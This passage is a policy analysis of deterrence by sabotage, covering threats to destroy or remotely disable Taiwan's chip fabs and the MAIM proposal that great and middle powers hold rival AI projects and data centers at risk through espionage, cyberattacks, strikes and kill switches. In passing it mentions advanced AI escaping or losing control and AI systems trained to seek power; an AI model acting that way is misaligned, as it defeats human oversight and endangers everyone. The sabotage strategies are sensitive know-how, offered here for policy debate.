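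Destroying the fabs while Taiwan's army could still win would also weaken its defence, because Taiwan's weapons makers would lose any chips they buy at home. Waiting until defeat was certain would avoid this, but by then it might be too late to destroy the fabs.

Despite his doubts, Cliff thought the proposal deserved to be taken seriously, because anything that made an attack more damaging to China "can only contribute" to deterrence. That is true of sea mines but not always of a plan to destroy the fabs, which brings a risk of accidents and could give the United States less reason to come to Taiwan's aid.

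Chan preferred to use TSMC against pressure short of war, such as the Chinese fishing boats and dredgers that swarm around Taiwan's outlying Matsu islands, and Chinese military flights near Taiwan. He suggested that TSMC could quietly delay a $2.8 billion expansion of its Nanjing plant, or that Taiwan could hold up chip exports, without officially admitting to either. Threats of small delays are more credible than a threat to destroy the factories. But Chan's insistence on deniability is a problem, because a delay can change what Beijing does only if Beijing recognises it as punishment and knows what would end it.

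### An embargo used up in peacetime

The National Interest's *Can America Prevent a Chinese Invasion of Taiwan?* asked whether an American embargo on chipmaking technology would deter China more effectively than a threat by Taiwan to destroy its own factories. An embargo would not require Taiwan to destroy its fabs or anyone to rely on explosives. But it would have to hold for years after Taiwan fell, when participating countries might badly want the chips the captured fabs could make.

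The United States imposed sweeping export controls on China in October 2022, without waiting for an invasion. In *Deterrence Gap*, McKinney and Harris (2024) call this a mistake in terms of deterrence. They would have kept China dependent on Taiwan's chips for as long as possible. "Soon, nothing will be left to take away," they write. They expected China to replace most of the simpler chips with its own. They thought it would make limited numbers of advanced chips at 7 and perhaps 5 nanometers, but get no further until it had built its own EUV supply chain, which might take until the end of the decade or longer.

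Export controls also make Taiwan's fabs more valuable to an invader, who could get around the controls by capturing them. McKinney concludes that the threat to destroy the fabs has become more necessary. That may well be true, but the threat has also become weaker, as changing the numbers in the worked example shows. Suppose the controls raise the value of intact fabs to the invader from 15 to 30 and cut the extra damage from a chip shortage from 30 to 5. Losses from the war stay at 70.

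| | Before export controls | After export controls |
|---|---|---|
| Attack, fabs survive | 85 + 15 − 70 = 30 | 85 + 30 − 70 = 45 |
| Attack, fabs destroyed | 85 − 70 − 30 = −15 | 85 − 70 − 5 = 10 |

Before the export controls, an invader that was sure Taiwan's fabs would be destroyed would not have attacked, because the resulting chip shortage would have made conquest a net loss. The controls have already imposed much of that shortage, so the invader would now attack anyway. Destroying the fabs would still keep the invader from gaining them, however valuable they are, but they were never the main reason for the invasion. The controls probably strengthen the threat against SMIC's plants, however, because China relies on them more as it buys less from Taiwan.

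The controls could even lead China to make the threat itself. McKinney and Harris suggest that if China built its own supply chain while the United States still depended on Taiwan, Beijing could threaten to destroy TSMC to frighten Washington into a settlement.

By 2024 the authors relied much less on the threat to destroy the fabs. They put the chance of an invasion within ten years near the top of a range from 51 to 80 percent, while only 10 percent of surveyed specialists thought an invasion likely. But they described "scorched tech", together with the threat of an insurgency, as a stopgap until stronger deterrents were ready. Those included a Taiwanese reserve force that could fight on indefinitely and, from about 2030, new American bombers and submarines.

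### Could China run a captured fab?

Taiwan's government says demolition is unnecessary. In October 2022 Chen Ming-tong, then head of Taiwan's intelligence service, told lawmakers that the government had no plan to disable the fabs in a war. McKinney and Harris report him saying that even if China seized the "golden hen", it "won't be able to lay golden eggs". David Sacks of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, argued in 2023 that threatening to destroy TSMC was unnecessary and counterproductive. Others argued that Chinese engineers couldn't run the plants without parts and support from ASML and other foreign companies.

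McKinney thinks such statements are almost an invitation to take TSMC. He and Harris call it "deeply naive" to assume that China would never learn to use the plants it captured. About a tenth of Taiwan's specialist chip workforce had already moved to China, and they expect that an occupier could bribe or force many of the rest to cooperate. They also doubt that other countries would keep supplies from the plants. Chinese companies had got more out of an older generation of Western lithography machines than many observers expected, and McKinney expects them to reach a "good enough" solution with EUV machines too.

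Some people in China have considered what the country could gain from Taiwan's chip industry. In June 2022 Chen Wenling, chief economist of a research centre overseen by China's main planning agency, said that if the West imposed sanctions on China like those on Russia, China should take Taiwan and "seize TSMC". Censors removed the remark. That December the columnist Chen Feng called the industry a springboard for China's economic transformation. Two commentators' remarks don't establish what China's leaders think, and McKinney accepts that the quotations aren't decisive.

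If foreign companies stopped sending parts and the engineers fled, demolishing the fabs would add almost nothing at first. A captured fab would soon stop anyway, and China would face the same chip shortage as if the building had burned. Demolition would matter more over a decade, because it would leave no machines for Chinese engineers to repair, study or copy. McKinney and Harris's own estimates suggest that this advantage would come late. If China needs until the end of the decade or longer to build an EUV supply chain, it would probably struggle for years to make spare parts for captured EUV machines. Having working machines to take apart would speed this up, but nobody can say by how much.

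The threat of demolition therefore adds something to deterrence, but mostly the loss of a benefit that China might gain some years after the war. A government that invades for national unity probably won't care much about losing that benefit. McKinney himself says the more recent threat to disable the machines remotely improves deterrence only "on the margin".

### Disabling the machines from a distance

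In May 2024 Bloomberg reported that ASML and TSMC could remotely disable their most advanced chipmaking machines if China invaded. According to McKinney's account of the story, the Dutch government had rehearsed a remote shutdown, and Taiwan's new technology minister implied that a command could reach the machines over the internet. McKinney calls this the "soft kill" option and in some ways prefers it to explosives, because one command could stop all the machines at nearly the same moment with less risk of an accident, and because the involvement of ASML and the Dutch government would make the threat more believable.

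An invader could stop the command to destroy the factories from getting through by cutting Taiwan's fifteen fibre-optic internet cables before landing and jamming satellite links. Chinese vessels have already cut the two cables that serve Matsu, supposedly by accident. McKinney recommends that Taiwan get access to Starlink or Amazon's Project Kuiper, whose satellites relay data to one another, because he considers OneWeb, the satellite service Taiwan was acquiring, easier to jam.

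Engineers could reverse the arrangement, so that each machine stopped unless it regularly received permission to continue. Cutting the cables would then disable the machines instead of protecting them. But an earthquake or a ship's anchor could also cut the cables in peacetime, which would bring back the risk of accidents that McKinney hoped to avoid.

A remote shutdown is also easier to reverse than an explosion. ASML could presumably restart the machines after a failed invasion, which makes the decision to disable them easier and the threat therefore more believable. But if McKinney is right that Chinese engineers could learn to run EUV machines without ASML's help, they might also eventually learn to replace the disabled software and restart the machines. The switch also affects only the most advanced production lines, so an occupier could still try to run TSMC's older ones.

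### Whose threat it would be

McKinney insists that the proposal never called for the United States to act alone, only to support Taiwan's leaders, who would have to announce the threat themselves. The original article was less clear, saying that "the United States and Taiwan should lay plans" for the scorched-earth strategy. China's government exploited the ambiguity. Its Taiwan Affairs Office published a full-page rebuttal in December 2021, and sources linked to China then spread the claim that the United States intended to blow up TSMC, almost always omitting that this would be a response to an invasion. In May 2023 Taiwan's defence minister said that the island wouldn't let the United States destroy its chip industry even if China attacked.

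An American threat would have some advantages. Washington wouldn't have to govern an occupied island afterwards, and it might care more than Taiwan about keeping the fabs out of Chinese hands. But bombing or sabotaging them would mean attacking a friendly country's property, probably during a battle. It would also undermine the original plan, which McKinney and Harris say depends on the United States doing nothing that Beijing would regard as an act of war. If China expected American strikes on Taiwan, it might attack American forces first.

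American politicians also disagree about why the fabs matter. Flournoy wanted them to survive because the world economy needs them. Trump, then running for president again, told Bloomberg in July 2024 that China would hesitate to bombard Taiwan because it didn't want to lose the plants, which he called the "apple of President Xi's eye". McKinney suspects this overstates their importance to Xi. If Trump was right, the fabs protect Taiwan from bombardment only while China hopes to capture them intact, and a credible plan to destroy them would remove that protection.

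Harris would prefer Taiwan and its neighbours to deter China themselves. In the ChinaTalk interview he said that if he were Taiwanese, he wouldn't want his country's safety to depend on who was in the White House. But Taiwan's officials have rejected that role, and they have good reasons. Wiring the fabs for destruction would worry customers, and voters might wonder whether their government already expected to lose. The officials' refusal, however, leaves Beijing with little reason to believe the threat. McKinney and Harris accept that China could understandably conclude that it would capture the industry intact. Taiwan might still have a secret plan, but it could deter Beijing only to the extent that Beijing disbelieved Taiwan's denials.

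## Sabotage of AI projects as a deterrent between great powers

In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang published *Superintelligence Strategy*, which applied deterrence to AI development. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation; Schmidt used to run Google; and Wang founded Scale AI, which prepares training data. They argued that no great power would let a rival become the only one with superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds people at nearly every mental task. Each would sabotage the other's project before that happened, and the expectation of sabotage should deter both from seeking sole possession. They called this stand-off Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction (MAD), the Cold War situation in which either superpower could destroy the other even after suffering a nuclear attack.

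A state that burned its own fabs would give up its property to punish an invader. Under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a state attacks its rival's property to make the rival's AI project fail, which is deterrence by denial. This removes part of the commitment problem, because a state that really feared a rival's AI would want to attack anyway, so it would be giving what Schelling calls a warning rather than a threat. Most critics doubt that the state could detect the danger in time or do enough about it.

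### Why a rival's success and failure are both dangerous

If an American company built superintelligence and kept control of it, the United States could develop new weapons much faster than anyone else. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to MAIM's critics, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) suggest that the United States might even be able to overcome its rivals' nuclear deterrents. They doubt that an American promise to use such AI peacefully would reassure Russia, and nobody could enforce the promise afterwards. If the company lost control, the AI would endanger everyone, including America's allies. A rival therefore doesn't have to predict whether the company will keep control, because it is in danger either way unless the project fails.

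They most fear an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems take over AI research completely and design their own successors. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, question whether one country would pull so far ahead. They estimated at the time that China was only about six months behind the United States and could very likely steal a leading model if it wanted to. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, adds that China's fate would depend on the gap between the two countries' AI, so being a week late to superintelligence wouldn't matter much in itself. MAIM's defenders accept this. One of them commented on Wildeford and Delaney's essay that stealing a model is arguably a form of sabotage too, since it narrows the gap. But if AI research sped up enough, a lead of a few months could still become overwhelming.

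MAIM works best when a recursion runs at a moderate speed. If AI research accelerates slowly, rivals can keep up and have little reason to attack. If it takes off within days, they have a strong reason to attack but no time to do it. Hendrycks and Khoja say that most projections give a recursion months to years to produce superintelligence, which would be enough time for an attack.

In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr, a strategist at the American research organisation RAND, expects slower and more uneven progress. He thinks superintelligence will come in many small steps, earlier in some fields than in others, and that many of its benefits will take years to reach factories or the battlefield. In that case, no single moment would give one country control over the rest or justify an attack.

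### Whether sabotage is already the default

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang thought the great powers were already approaching a stand-off of this kind. Hendrycks and Khoja point out that the biggest data centers are too large and hot to bury easily, and that most AI companies have remarkably lax security. They add that a powerful state could block the supply of the best AI hardware for months or years. Intelligence agencies and military cyber units also routinely spy on rivals' technology and prepare to disrupt it.

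This is decent evidence that states could sabotage each other's AI projects, but it doesn't show that the prospect restrains anyone. Wildeford and Delaney note that governments regard training an AI model as normal and firing missiles at a data center as unacceptable. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue in *Against racing to AGI* (2025) that MAIM works only if leaders already believe in it, since a government that doesn't expect an attack has no reason to hold back. In *Refining MAIM* (2025), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, asks why, if AI is so threatening, states have so far gone no further than export controls to stop it.

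Hendrycks and Khoja reply that norms adapt to strategic realities, and that MAD would have sounded absurd in 1930. Their forecast may prove right, but until leaders share the belief, a state might attack a project whose owners didn't know they were provoking anyone.

### The ladder and the measures to keep it steady

Under MAIM, interference follows an escalation ladder, a sequence of steps from mild to severe. A worried state starts with espionage, then moves to covert sabotage, open cyberattacks and physical strikes on data centers. The top step is wider hostilities against targets unrelated to AI, which would be punishment rather than denial. Moving up one step at a time gives the target chances to back down and lets the attacker find out whether milder interference is enough. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) describes a similar ladder and includes the destruction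 of chip supply chains among its most extreme steps.

The original proposal also contains measures to prevent escalation. States would discuss in advance which projects would provoke an attack. They would build data centers in remote areas, where a strike would kill few civilians, and let rivals verify where their chips are and inspect how they use them.

Building data centers in remote places makes the threat of a strike more credible because the strike would do less harm, but it requires owners to make their data centers easier to attack. Hendrycks and Khoja also advise against protecting AI projects from sabotage in ways that a rival could see as a drastic escalation. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 set a precedent by limiting missile defenses that might have undermined nuclear deterrence, but AI would need a finer balance. Barnett and Scher explain that security would have to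 be strong enough to keep terrorists from stealing a model, yet weak enough for rival governments to see what is happening and interfere.

MAIM would also have difficulty winning political support in the United States. TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, an op-ed promoting MAIM, urges the country to expand its cyberattack capabilities and make clear that rivals' destabilising projects will provoke retaliation. But MAIM also requires leaving American data centers exposed, which American politicians would probably accept much less readily.

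### Seeing what a rival is doing

A state can't sabotage a dangerous project in time unless it knows the project exists. Arnold (2025) argues in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* that MAIM relies too much on counting chips and data centers, which are fairly easy to see. Better algorithms, new model designs and more efficient use of data can matter just as much and are much easier to hide. His example is DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025 that cost considerably less to develop than leading American models and surprised senior officials in Washington.

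Arnold describes two mistakes the United States might make. It might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud-computing programme, take this for a bid for superintelligence and attack. Or it might fail to notice a new kind of model and do nothing.

Even a good intelligence service could raise mostly false alarms, because real bids for dominance would be rare. Suppose, for illustration, that a rival has 20 large projects, only one of which is a real bid, and that the service catches 90 percent of real bids and wrongly flags 10 percent of harmless projects. It can then expect 0.9 correct alarms and 1.9 false ones, so about two alarms in three would be false. A stricter standard of evidence would reduce false alarms but miss more real bids. False alarms also weaken deterrence, because a rival that holds back from a bid could be sabotaged anyway.

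Arnold also worries that a laboratory might make a breakthrough and use it before anyone abroad understood what had happened. China and the United States would both know this, and either might attack first if it suspected the other was about to attack. Closer monitoring helps only up to a point, because spies who can judge a project's progress can often steal its results too. A state might also spread false information to make its project look less advanced than it was.

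In their reply, Hendrycks and Khoja agree that poor visibility makes conflict more likely, but say the race for superintelligence creates this risk whether or not anyone adopts MAIM. They see inspections and regular talks as the remedy, and think the threat of sabotage would give states a reason to accept them. Their point about the race is fair, since a frightened government with no doctrine might still attack on bad evidence.

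Inspections would be hard to start. MIRI points out that the argument is circular, because a state needs inspections to know when to carry out its threat, but needs a believable threat to get the inspections. A state could instead threaten targets that are easy to see, such as harmless AI projects or property unrelated to AI, until its rival admitted inspectors. MIRI considers this unprecedented and expects states to resist it as blackmail. Inspections seem more likely to come from a bargain in which both sides admit inspectors at the same time, which would require a good deal of trust or fear beforehand.

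### Where to draw the line

Hendrycks's example of a red line, an act that would trigger sabotage, is running thousands of AIs that do AI research without people. MIRI objects that waiting for this is "as late in the game as one could possibly react". A company could also approach the line gradually, since each new model does a little more of the research than the last. Strategists call this salami slicing, because each step seems too small to justify a fight.

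An earlier line based on what models can do also has problems. A model built to write better software will probably be better at AI research too, so a ban on dangerous abilities could easily become a ban on useful ones. A foreign government would have to judge a model's abilities from a distance, and even developers can't reliably predict how good their next model will be at a given task. Developers can also make a model considerably more capable after training by giving it better tools.

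Hendrycks and Khoja answer that deterrence doesn't need a precise threshold. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, and no rival has tested how destructive it would have to be. Laws use vague words such as "reasonable" and still influence how people behave. Hendrycks and Khoja also say that if talks fail to clear up a misunderstanding, an early, mild act of sabotage can show a rival that it has gone too far.

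The comparison with cyberattacks is only partly convincing. A national blackout is obvious, even if nobody has said how long it must last before Washington retaliates. The share of a company's research that AI does is less visible, so two governments might disagree about the facts as well as the threshold. Mild sabotage could also be mistaken for an ordinary technical failure, in which case the rival wouldn't learn anything from it.

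### Delay may not be enough

MIRI doubts that sabotage could make a determined state's AI project fail. Developers track a model's performance closely during training and can return to an earlier saved version if something goes wrong. Chips are also spread among many sites and owners. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11 percent of the centrifuges it could have reached. In two series of war games about advanced AI, players representing the United States and China often secretly sabotaged each other's projects. This slowed both sides, but MIRI had not seen a game in which espionage, cyberattacks or even strikes stopped AI development. Such games are weak evidence because their results depend on what the designers and players assume.

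Delay is a poor deterrent because the prize is so large. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a state values superintelligence at 1,000 and its project costs 50. The project is worth trying if its chance of success is above 5 percent. If sabotage cuts that chance from 50 percent to 20 percent, the state still expects to gain 200 − 50, or 150. To deter it, a rival would have to threaten expected damage of more than 150, three times the project's cost, so destroying the project wouldn't be enough. This is why MIRI thinks MAIM would end up relying on punishment, which would mean attacking targets other than AI and a greater danger of war. A cautious government might give up sooner, because this calculation leaves out aversion to risk.

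Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Mazarr made a related objection in *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage*. A state that stops its project to avoid sabotage loses about as much as it would if the project were sabotaged, so it might as well continue and hope the sabotage doesn't happen.

Hendrycks and Khoja say MAIM can be useful even if it doesn't stop a rival. Protecting a project takes money and effort away from research, and threats aimed at the most dangerous methods might steer the rival towards safer ones. A rival that ignored every warning would reveal its intentions, which would help other states justify stronger action. Hendrycks and Khoja also still believe the stronger claim that nobody would dare to make a bid for dominance.

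However, it has a good answer to Rehman and his colleagues. A state that faces sabotage only for an intelligence recursion can give that up and keep the rest of its AI industry, so holding back is better than being attacked. But this works only if both sides can tell a recursion from ordinary AI research, which brings back the problem of the red line.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use a game to show how the prospect of interference might change the decision to race. In the version that advocates of racing have in mind, each country gets a payoff of 3 if neither races and 2 if both do. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. With these payoffs, racing is the better choice whatever the other country does. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum lower the payoff for racing alone from 4 to 3, partly because rivals might steal the winner's models or sabotage its projects. They also lower each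 country's payoff from 2 to 1 if both race, because of the dangers of a race.

| | Other country holds back | Other country races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 3 | 0 |
| Race | 3 (was 4) | 1 (was 2) |

With the new numbers, a country does equally well by racing or holding back if its rival holds back, but does better by racing if its rival races. A country with any doubt about its rival would therefore race. Holding back could be the better choice only if the prospect of sabotage lowered the payoff from racing alone below 3, and then only for a country fairly confident that its rival would also hold back. The paper uses the numbers only to rank the outcomes, so they can't be used to estimate how much sabotage that would take.

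### If big data centers stop mattering, or become too hard to sabotage

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect any deterrent effect to fade. Better algorithms and chips reduce the computing power needed for a given level of AI, and developers may learn to train models across many smaller sites. Destroying a few large data centers would no longer hold back the most advanced work. Repeated sabotage might also stop working as defenders fixed each weakness, which Barnett and Scher list as an open question.

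Hendrycks and Khoja partly accept this. They hope MAIM will hold for some years, until states can move to a system they can verify. The defender who commented on Wildeford and Delaney's essay added that states might agree to keep their computing power concentrated even when they no longer needed to. That would mean giving up a technical advantage so that others could continue to threaten them, which states would probably do only as part of a wider agreement.

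Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think a delay could still give researchers time to make AI safer, but they are unsure about the overall effect. States that sabotage each other's AI projects might train AI systems to outdo a powerful enemy, which could encourage the systems to seek power.

Better security creates a different danger. AI companies could use large numbers of AI systems to find and fix weaknesses in their software, and states may guard important projects much more closely. If covert sabotage and cyberattacks stopped working, states would have no way to stop a rival's project short of a missile strike. A government that wrongly believed a data center was training the most advanced model might then have to choose between doing nothing and risking nuclear war.

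Hendrycks and Khoja argue that securing AI projects against all these threats would take a lot of time and effort and slow a company's research. A state that secured its projects anyway, and refused to negotiate, would show others that it was dangerous. But companies also have innocent reasons to improve security, such as keeping out criminals and commercial spies, so a rival can't infer much from better security.

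Several American strategists now recommend hardening AI projects against attack. Mazarr would hide, disperse and defend parts of the American AI industry, promise not to attack China's, and invest in intelligence about it. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, want to make the American AI industry more resilient without slowing it down. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do roughly everything people can. These proposals would make a successful first strike less likely, so neither side would need to act as quickly. But hidden and dispersed projects are harder for a rival to check, and Mazarr admits that promises alone wouldn't overcome the distrust between the United States and China.

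### The comparison with nuclear weapons

Wildeford and Delaney list seven conditions that they think made nuclear deterrence work, and find that AI meets none of them clearly.

| Condition for nuclear deterrence | The difficulty with AI |
|---|---|
| A launch is an unmistakable act | AI advances gradually, so nobody knows which advance should trigger a response |
| Each side can see an attack coming | A state might hide a project, or outsiders might misjudge what its AI can do |
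| The victim knows who attacked | AI could imitate another country's methods |
| Enough weapons survive to strike back | Nobody knows whether defences would survive an attack by advanced AI |
| Retaliation almost certainly succeeds | The owner can rebuild a data center or move training elsewhere |
| Weapons stay under their owners' control | An advanced AI might escape control |
| Both sides understand all of this | Few governments think in these terms yet |

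Hendrycks and Khoja call this the wrong test. MAIM depends on disrupting a project before it is finished, not on retaliating after an attack as MAD does. They compare this disruption to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. They also argue that the saboteur doesn't need to be identifiable, because a state that expects someone to wreck its project has less reason to start it.

That addresses the conditions about retaliation and attribution, but it makes MAIM look less stable. Mazarr says MAIM reverses the logic of the Cold War, when peace rested on neither side being able to win by striking first, because it requires both sides to be always ready to strike first. The Iran comparison also involves a strong state acting against a much weaker one, whereas China would be attacking a nuclear-armed superpower. Wildeford and Delaney note that the 2018 US nuclear policy left open a nuclear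 response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack, and they suspect that Chinese leaders might prefer the risk of American dominance to the risk of nuclear war.

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a review of such proposals, describes one in which the threat of retaliation protects data centers instead of putting them at risk. According to the review, Baum and colleagues suggested in 2022 that rival AI powers might coexist fairly peacefully if each could credibly threaten to retaliate for attacks on its essential AI infrastructure.

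A formal model shows why a race to AGI might be less stable than a nuclear stand-off. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a nuclear first strike has an up-front cost I. With probability π it disarms the enemy and wins a prize worth V, and otherwise it brings retaliation that does damage D. Waiting means survival and is worth about zero. A first strike therefore pays only if

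V > (I + (1 − π) × D) / π.

With illustrative values of 5 for I, 200 for D and 10 percent for π, the prize would have to be worth more than 1,850. If π, the chance of disarming the enemy, rose to 50 percent, a prize of just over 210 would be enough. Weapons that can survive a first strike keep π low and so make waiting the sensible choice.

The model has no equivalent protection for a country that falls behind in AI. If the leader succeeds, it dominates the follower completely, and if it loses control of its AI, the follower is ruined too. Because waiting is no longer safe, each side has a strong reason to move first. MAIM is meant to provide protection by letting the follower attack before the leader finishes. But the model assumes that AGI would bring complete domination, which Mazarr disputes and Wildeford and Delaney doubt. If the follower could keep a working nuclear deterrent, waiting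 would be safer.

### What a weaker state could use

Weaker states have at least as much motive for sabotage as great powers do. A country without a leading AI industry has no chance of winning the race and would still suffer if the winner dominated everyone or lost control of its AI. Hendrycks and Khoja mention Russia as a country with weak AI that might prefer outright war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their best models. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that a state unable to use cyberattacks or sabotage might see few other ways to survive. MAIM therefore becomes less stable as more states take an interest in it, because those with the fewest options short of war may be the most desperate.

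Most middle powers would also find the threat harder to carry out. Mazarr thinks even the United States and China couldn't hit hundreds of AI-related targets in each other's territory without using nuclear weapons. A smaller state might sabotage one site, but the leading AI power could move the work to another.

Retaliation is probably the bigger obstacle. Suppose a state expects to lose 100 if a rival gets superintelligence. A great power might be able to cut the rival's chance of success by 40 percentage points, which reduces its expected loss by 40. If it faces a 30 percent chance of retaliation that would do 100 in damage, it expects to lose 30 from attacking, so the attack makes sense. A middle power that could cut the rival's chance by only 10 points would gain 10 and still expect to lose 30, so its threat would not be believable even if it feared superintelligence just as much. In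 practice, the middle power probably faces a higher risk of retaliation than the great power, because the rival has less to fear from hitting back at a country without nuclear weapons.

A weaker state could try to lower the risk of retaliation by staying anonymous. Hendrycks and Khoja are right that unattributed sabotage can still discourage a project, but a state that hides its part in an attack can't easily say what would make the attacks stop. The leading AI power might also blame someone else. If Washington mistook a middle power's sabotage for China's, the mistake could start the great-power conflict that the middle power wanted to avoid.

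A middle power's threats would also lack MAIM's mutual character. If the United States and China can both sabotage each other's AI projects, each can hope that the other will match its restraint. A middle power that restrained only the United States would be asking it to let China catch up, and Washington would have a strong reason to refuse. The middle power would need leverage over both countries, or an agreement between them that it could help enforce.

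MIRI's alternative may suit weaker states better, although the essay proposing it deals mainly with the United States and China and leaves third parties aside. The alternative would draw the red line much earlier, at the making of advanced chips or their concentration in large data centers. Both are much easier to observe than a company's research, and should be easier still for governments that host chip suppliers, since the suppliers know what their customers have ordered. But such a line would hold back useful AI along with dangerous AI, so the leader would have to give up much more. A supplier country could enforce the line by refusing export licences, without spies or missiles, but this would only restrict access to new chips.

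## Proposals for middle powers to hold an AI leader's computing power at risk

A middle power that can't build superintelligence or stop others from building it can still ally itself with the United States or China and hope its patron wins the AI race. *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* (2025) calls this strategy the Vassal's Wager. For it to succeed, the patron must also keep control of the AI it builds, avoid a war with its rivals, and then respect the sovereignty of an ally that can no longer resist it. If the patron had a 50 percent chance of winning, 70 percent of keeping control, 80 percent of avoiding war and 70 percent of respecting its ally's sovereignty (invented figures, each assuming the earlier steps went well), the strategy would succeed slightly less than one time in five.

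An ally may have nothing left that its patron needs by the time the patron decides how to treat it. Holding the patron's computing power at risk is meant to preserve the ally's leverage. But *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* is pessimistic about countries that try this alone. Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea could delay a superpower's AI programme by withholding supplies, but the superpower would probably build its own supply chain in "a handful of years". Middle powers with nuclear weapons could threaten to use them, but the red line would be vague and they would have no milder step to take first.

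### A treaty with rising penalties

*How Middle Powers May Prevent the Development of Artificial Superintelligence*, a follow-up paper by the same researchers, proposes a treaty to stop everyone from building superintelligence, which middle powers could start without either superpower. Members would pressure other countries to accept inspections and limits like those drafted by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They would apply more pressure the more dangerous a country's activities were.

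| What triggers the step | What members do |
|---|---|
| A country stays outside the treaty | Restrict exports of AI hardware and software to it, and imports of its AI services |
| It pursues dangerous AI research without accepting inspections | Tighten export controls, then impose targeted sanctions |
| The research becomes more dangerous | Impose broad embargoes, then complete economic isolation |
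| The research becomes an extreme and imminent danger | Claim a right to use force in self-defence |

Treaty members would agree on the red lines in advance and respond to each breach together. The target would know what to expect and couldn't direct all its retaliation at whoever acted first. The early steps are fairly believable, but the final step, the strikes, is much less believable. The United Nations Charter allows self-defence against an armed attack, and a treaty can't make outsiders accept that AI research counts as one. Most members would also lack the means to carry out the strikes.

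The treaty would take effect once its members had at least 20 percent of the world's GDP and 20 percent of its population, so that no country would have to confront a superpower almost alone. The European Union, Japan, Britain, South Korea, Canada and Australia together have well over a fifth of the world's GDP but less than a tenth of its people. To meet the population requirement, they would need India or several other populous countries, most of which have little control over chip supplies. The thresholds also don't require Taiwan or South Korea to join, so the treaty could take effect without its members having much control over computing power.

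The researchers hope that each new member would increase the losses from staying out. Eventually one superpower could badly weaken the other by joining, and the last holdout would face isolation from the rest of the world. But they accept that even complete isolation may fail once a superpower thinks superintelligence is close. Suppose a superpower would lose 20 a year from isolation and values superintelligence at 60. It should stop if success is five years away, because it would lose 100, but carry on if success is two years away, because it would lose only 40. Withholding chips, unlike an embargo on cars or wine, might lengthen the wait.

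The treaty may therefore need to come soon. In a July 2026 interview (Rodriguez and Cox, 2026, *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*), the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo estimated an even chance that AI would fully automate AI research by the end of 2028. If that happens, a treaty that took three years to negotiate would come too late.

### Chips in exchange for access

Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, published a plan in 2026 that would let the United States keep building. Middle powers would help it stay ahead of China by supplying chips and diplomatic support. In return, their companies would get the best American AI on the same terms as American companies, and their armed forces would get comparable access. The plan assumes the United States needs this help, because nobody knows which superpower will develop superintelligence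 first or win the industrial race that follows.

The US government has already shown it can cut off foreign access to American AI models. In June 2026 it ordered the AI company Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended the models for everyone until the government lifted the order, according to Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026).

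A less confrontational option is to trade data centers for access to AI models. Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment, told 80,000 Hours, which produces a podcast about AI and other global problems, that American companies might guarantee equal access to a country that could build them a large data center within one to two years. He prefers deals with companies because the US government tends to bring unrelated disputes into negotiations, as it did with food standards in technology talks with Britain. The deals would also give the companies a reason to lobby Washington against restrictions. But Leicht doesn't think they would secure access to models that the government considers too dangerous for the open market.

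Hosting data centers would also give a middle power some leverage over chips that are already running, since it could cut their electricity without firing a missile. But a host that openly planned to do this would probably attract few data centers.

### Threatening to supply China

A middle power needs an alternative if the United States refuses to share its AI. Forethought thinks China is the only serious one, and that middle powers should be willing to sell chips and chipmaking equipment to China instead of the United States. This would hurt the United States more than withholding them, because its main rival would gain what the United States lost. Forethought admits that this is far outside what governments would now consider.

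The threat is least credible from the countries with the most to sell. By carrying it out, Taiwan would strengthen the state most likely to invade it, and Japan and South Korea rely on American forces for protection. The United States also claims control over many of these goods through its foreign direct product rule, which extends American export controls to foreign goods made with American technology. Leicht expects that Washington could also retaliate in unrelated areas, by imposing tariffs or withdrawing intelligence and support for Ukraine.

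China's free models make a middle power's threat to sell it chips even less believable. In *EU's AI Sovereignty Between Mythos and GLM 5.2*, Barczentewicz judged that GLM 5.2, a Chinese model anyone could download, was five to six months behind the strongest American models in June 2026. Suppose Washington cuts off a middle power that can still download Chinese models worth 50 to it. Selling chips to China might bring it better models and other benefits worth 70, but American retaliation would reduce that to 30, so it does better by downloading the free models and selling China nothing. If China stopped giving its models away, the middle power would have nothing without the deal, and the threat would become believable.

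### Kill switches to hold the leader to its promise

Even a fair bargain might not last. The United States has a reason to keep sharing its AI while it needs foreign chips. Once it has superintelligence, it might be strong enough to dominate its suppliers without more of their chips, and a threat to stop deliveries would do little to deter it. Forethought therefore suggests that middle powers demand kill switches on American data centers. If Washington withdrew their access to its AI, they could destroy the computing power its dominance would depend on.

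Forethought credits the idea to the AI Futures Project, the research group that Kokotajlo leads. In Plan A, the course recommended in the group's scenario *AI 2040*, the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence until 2040. Rodriguez and Cox explain that each country would either control switches on the other's new data centers or build its own in countries where the other could destroy them without killing anyone. China might build in Canada, for example, and the United States in Mongolia. If the deal collapsed, both sides would lose the compute they had added since signing it.

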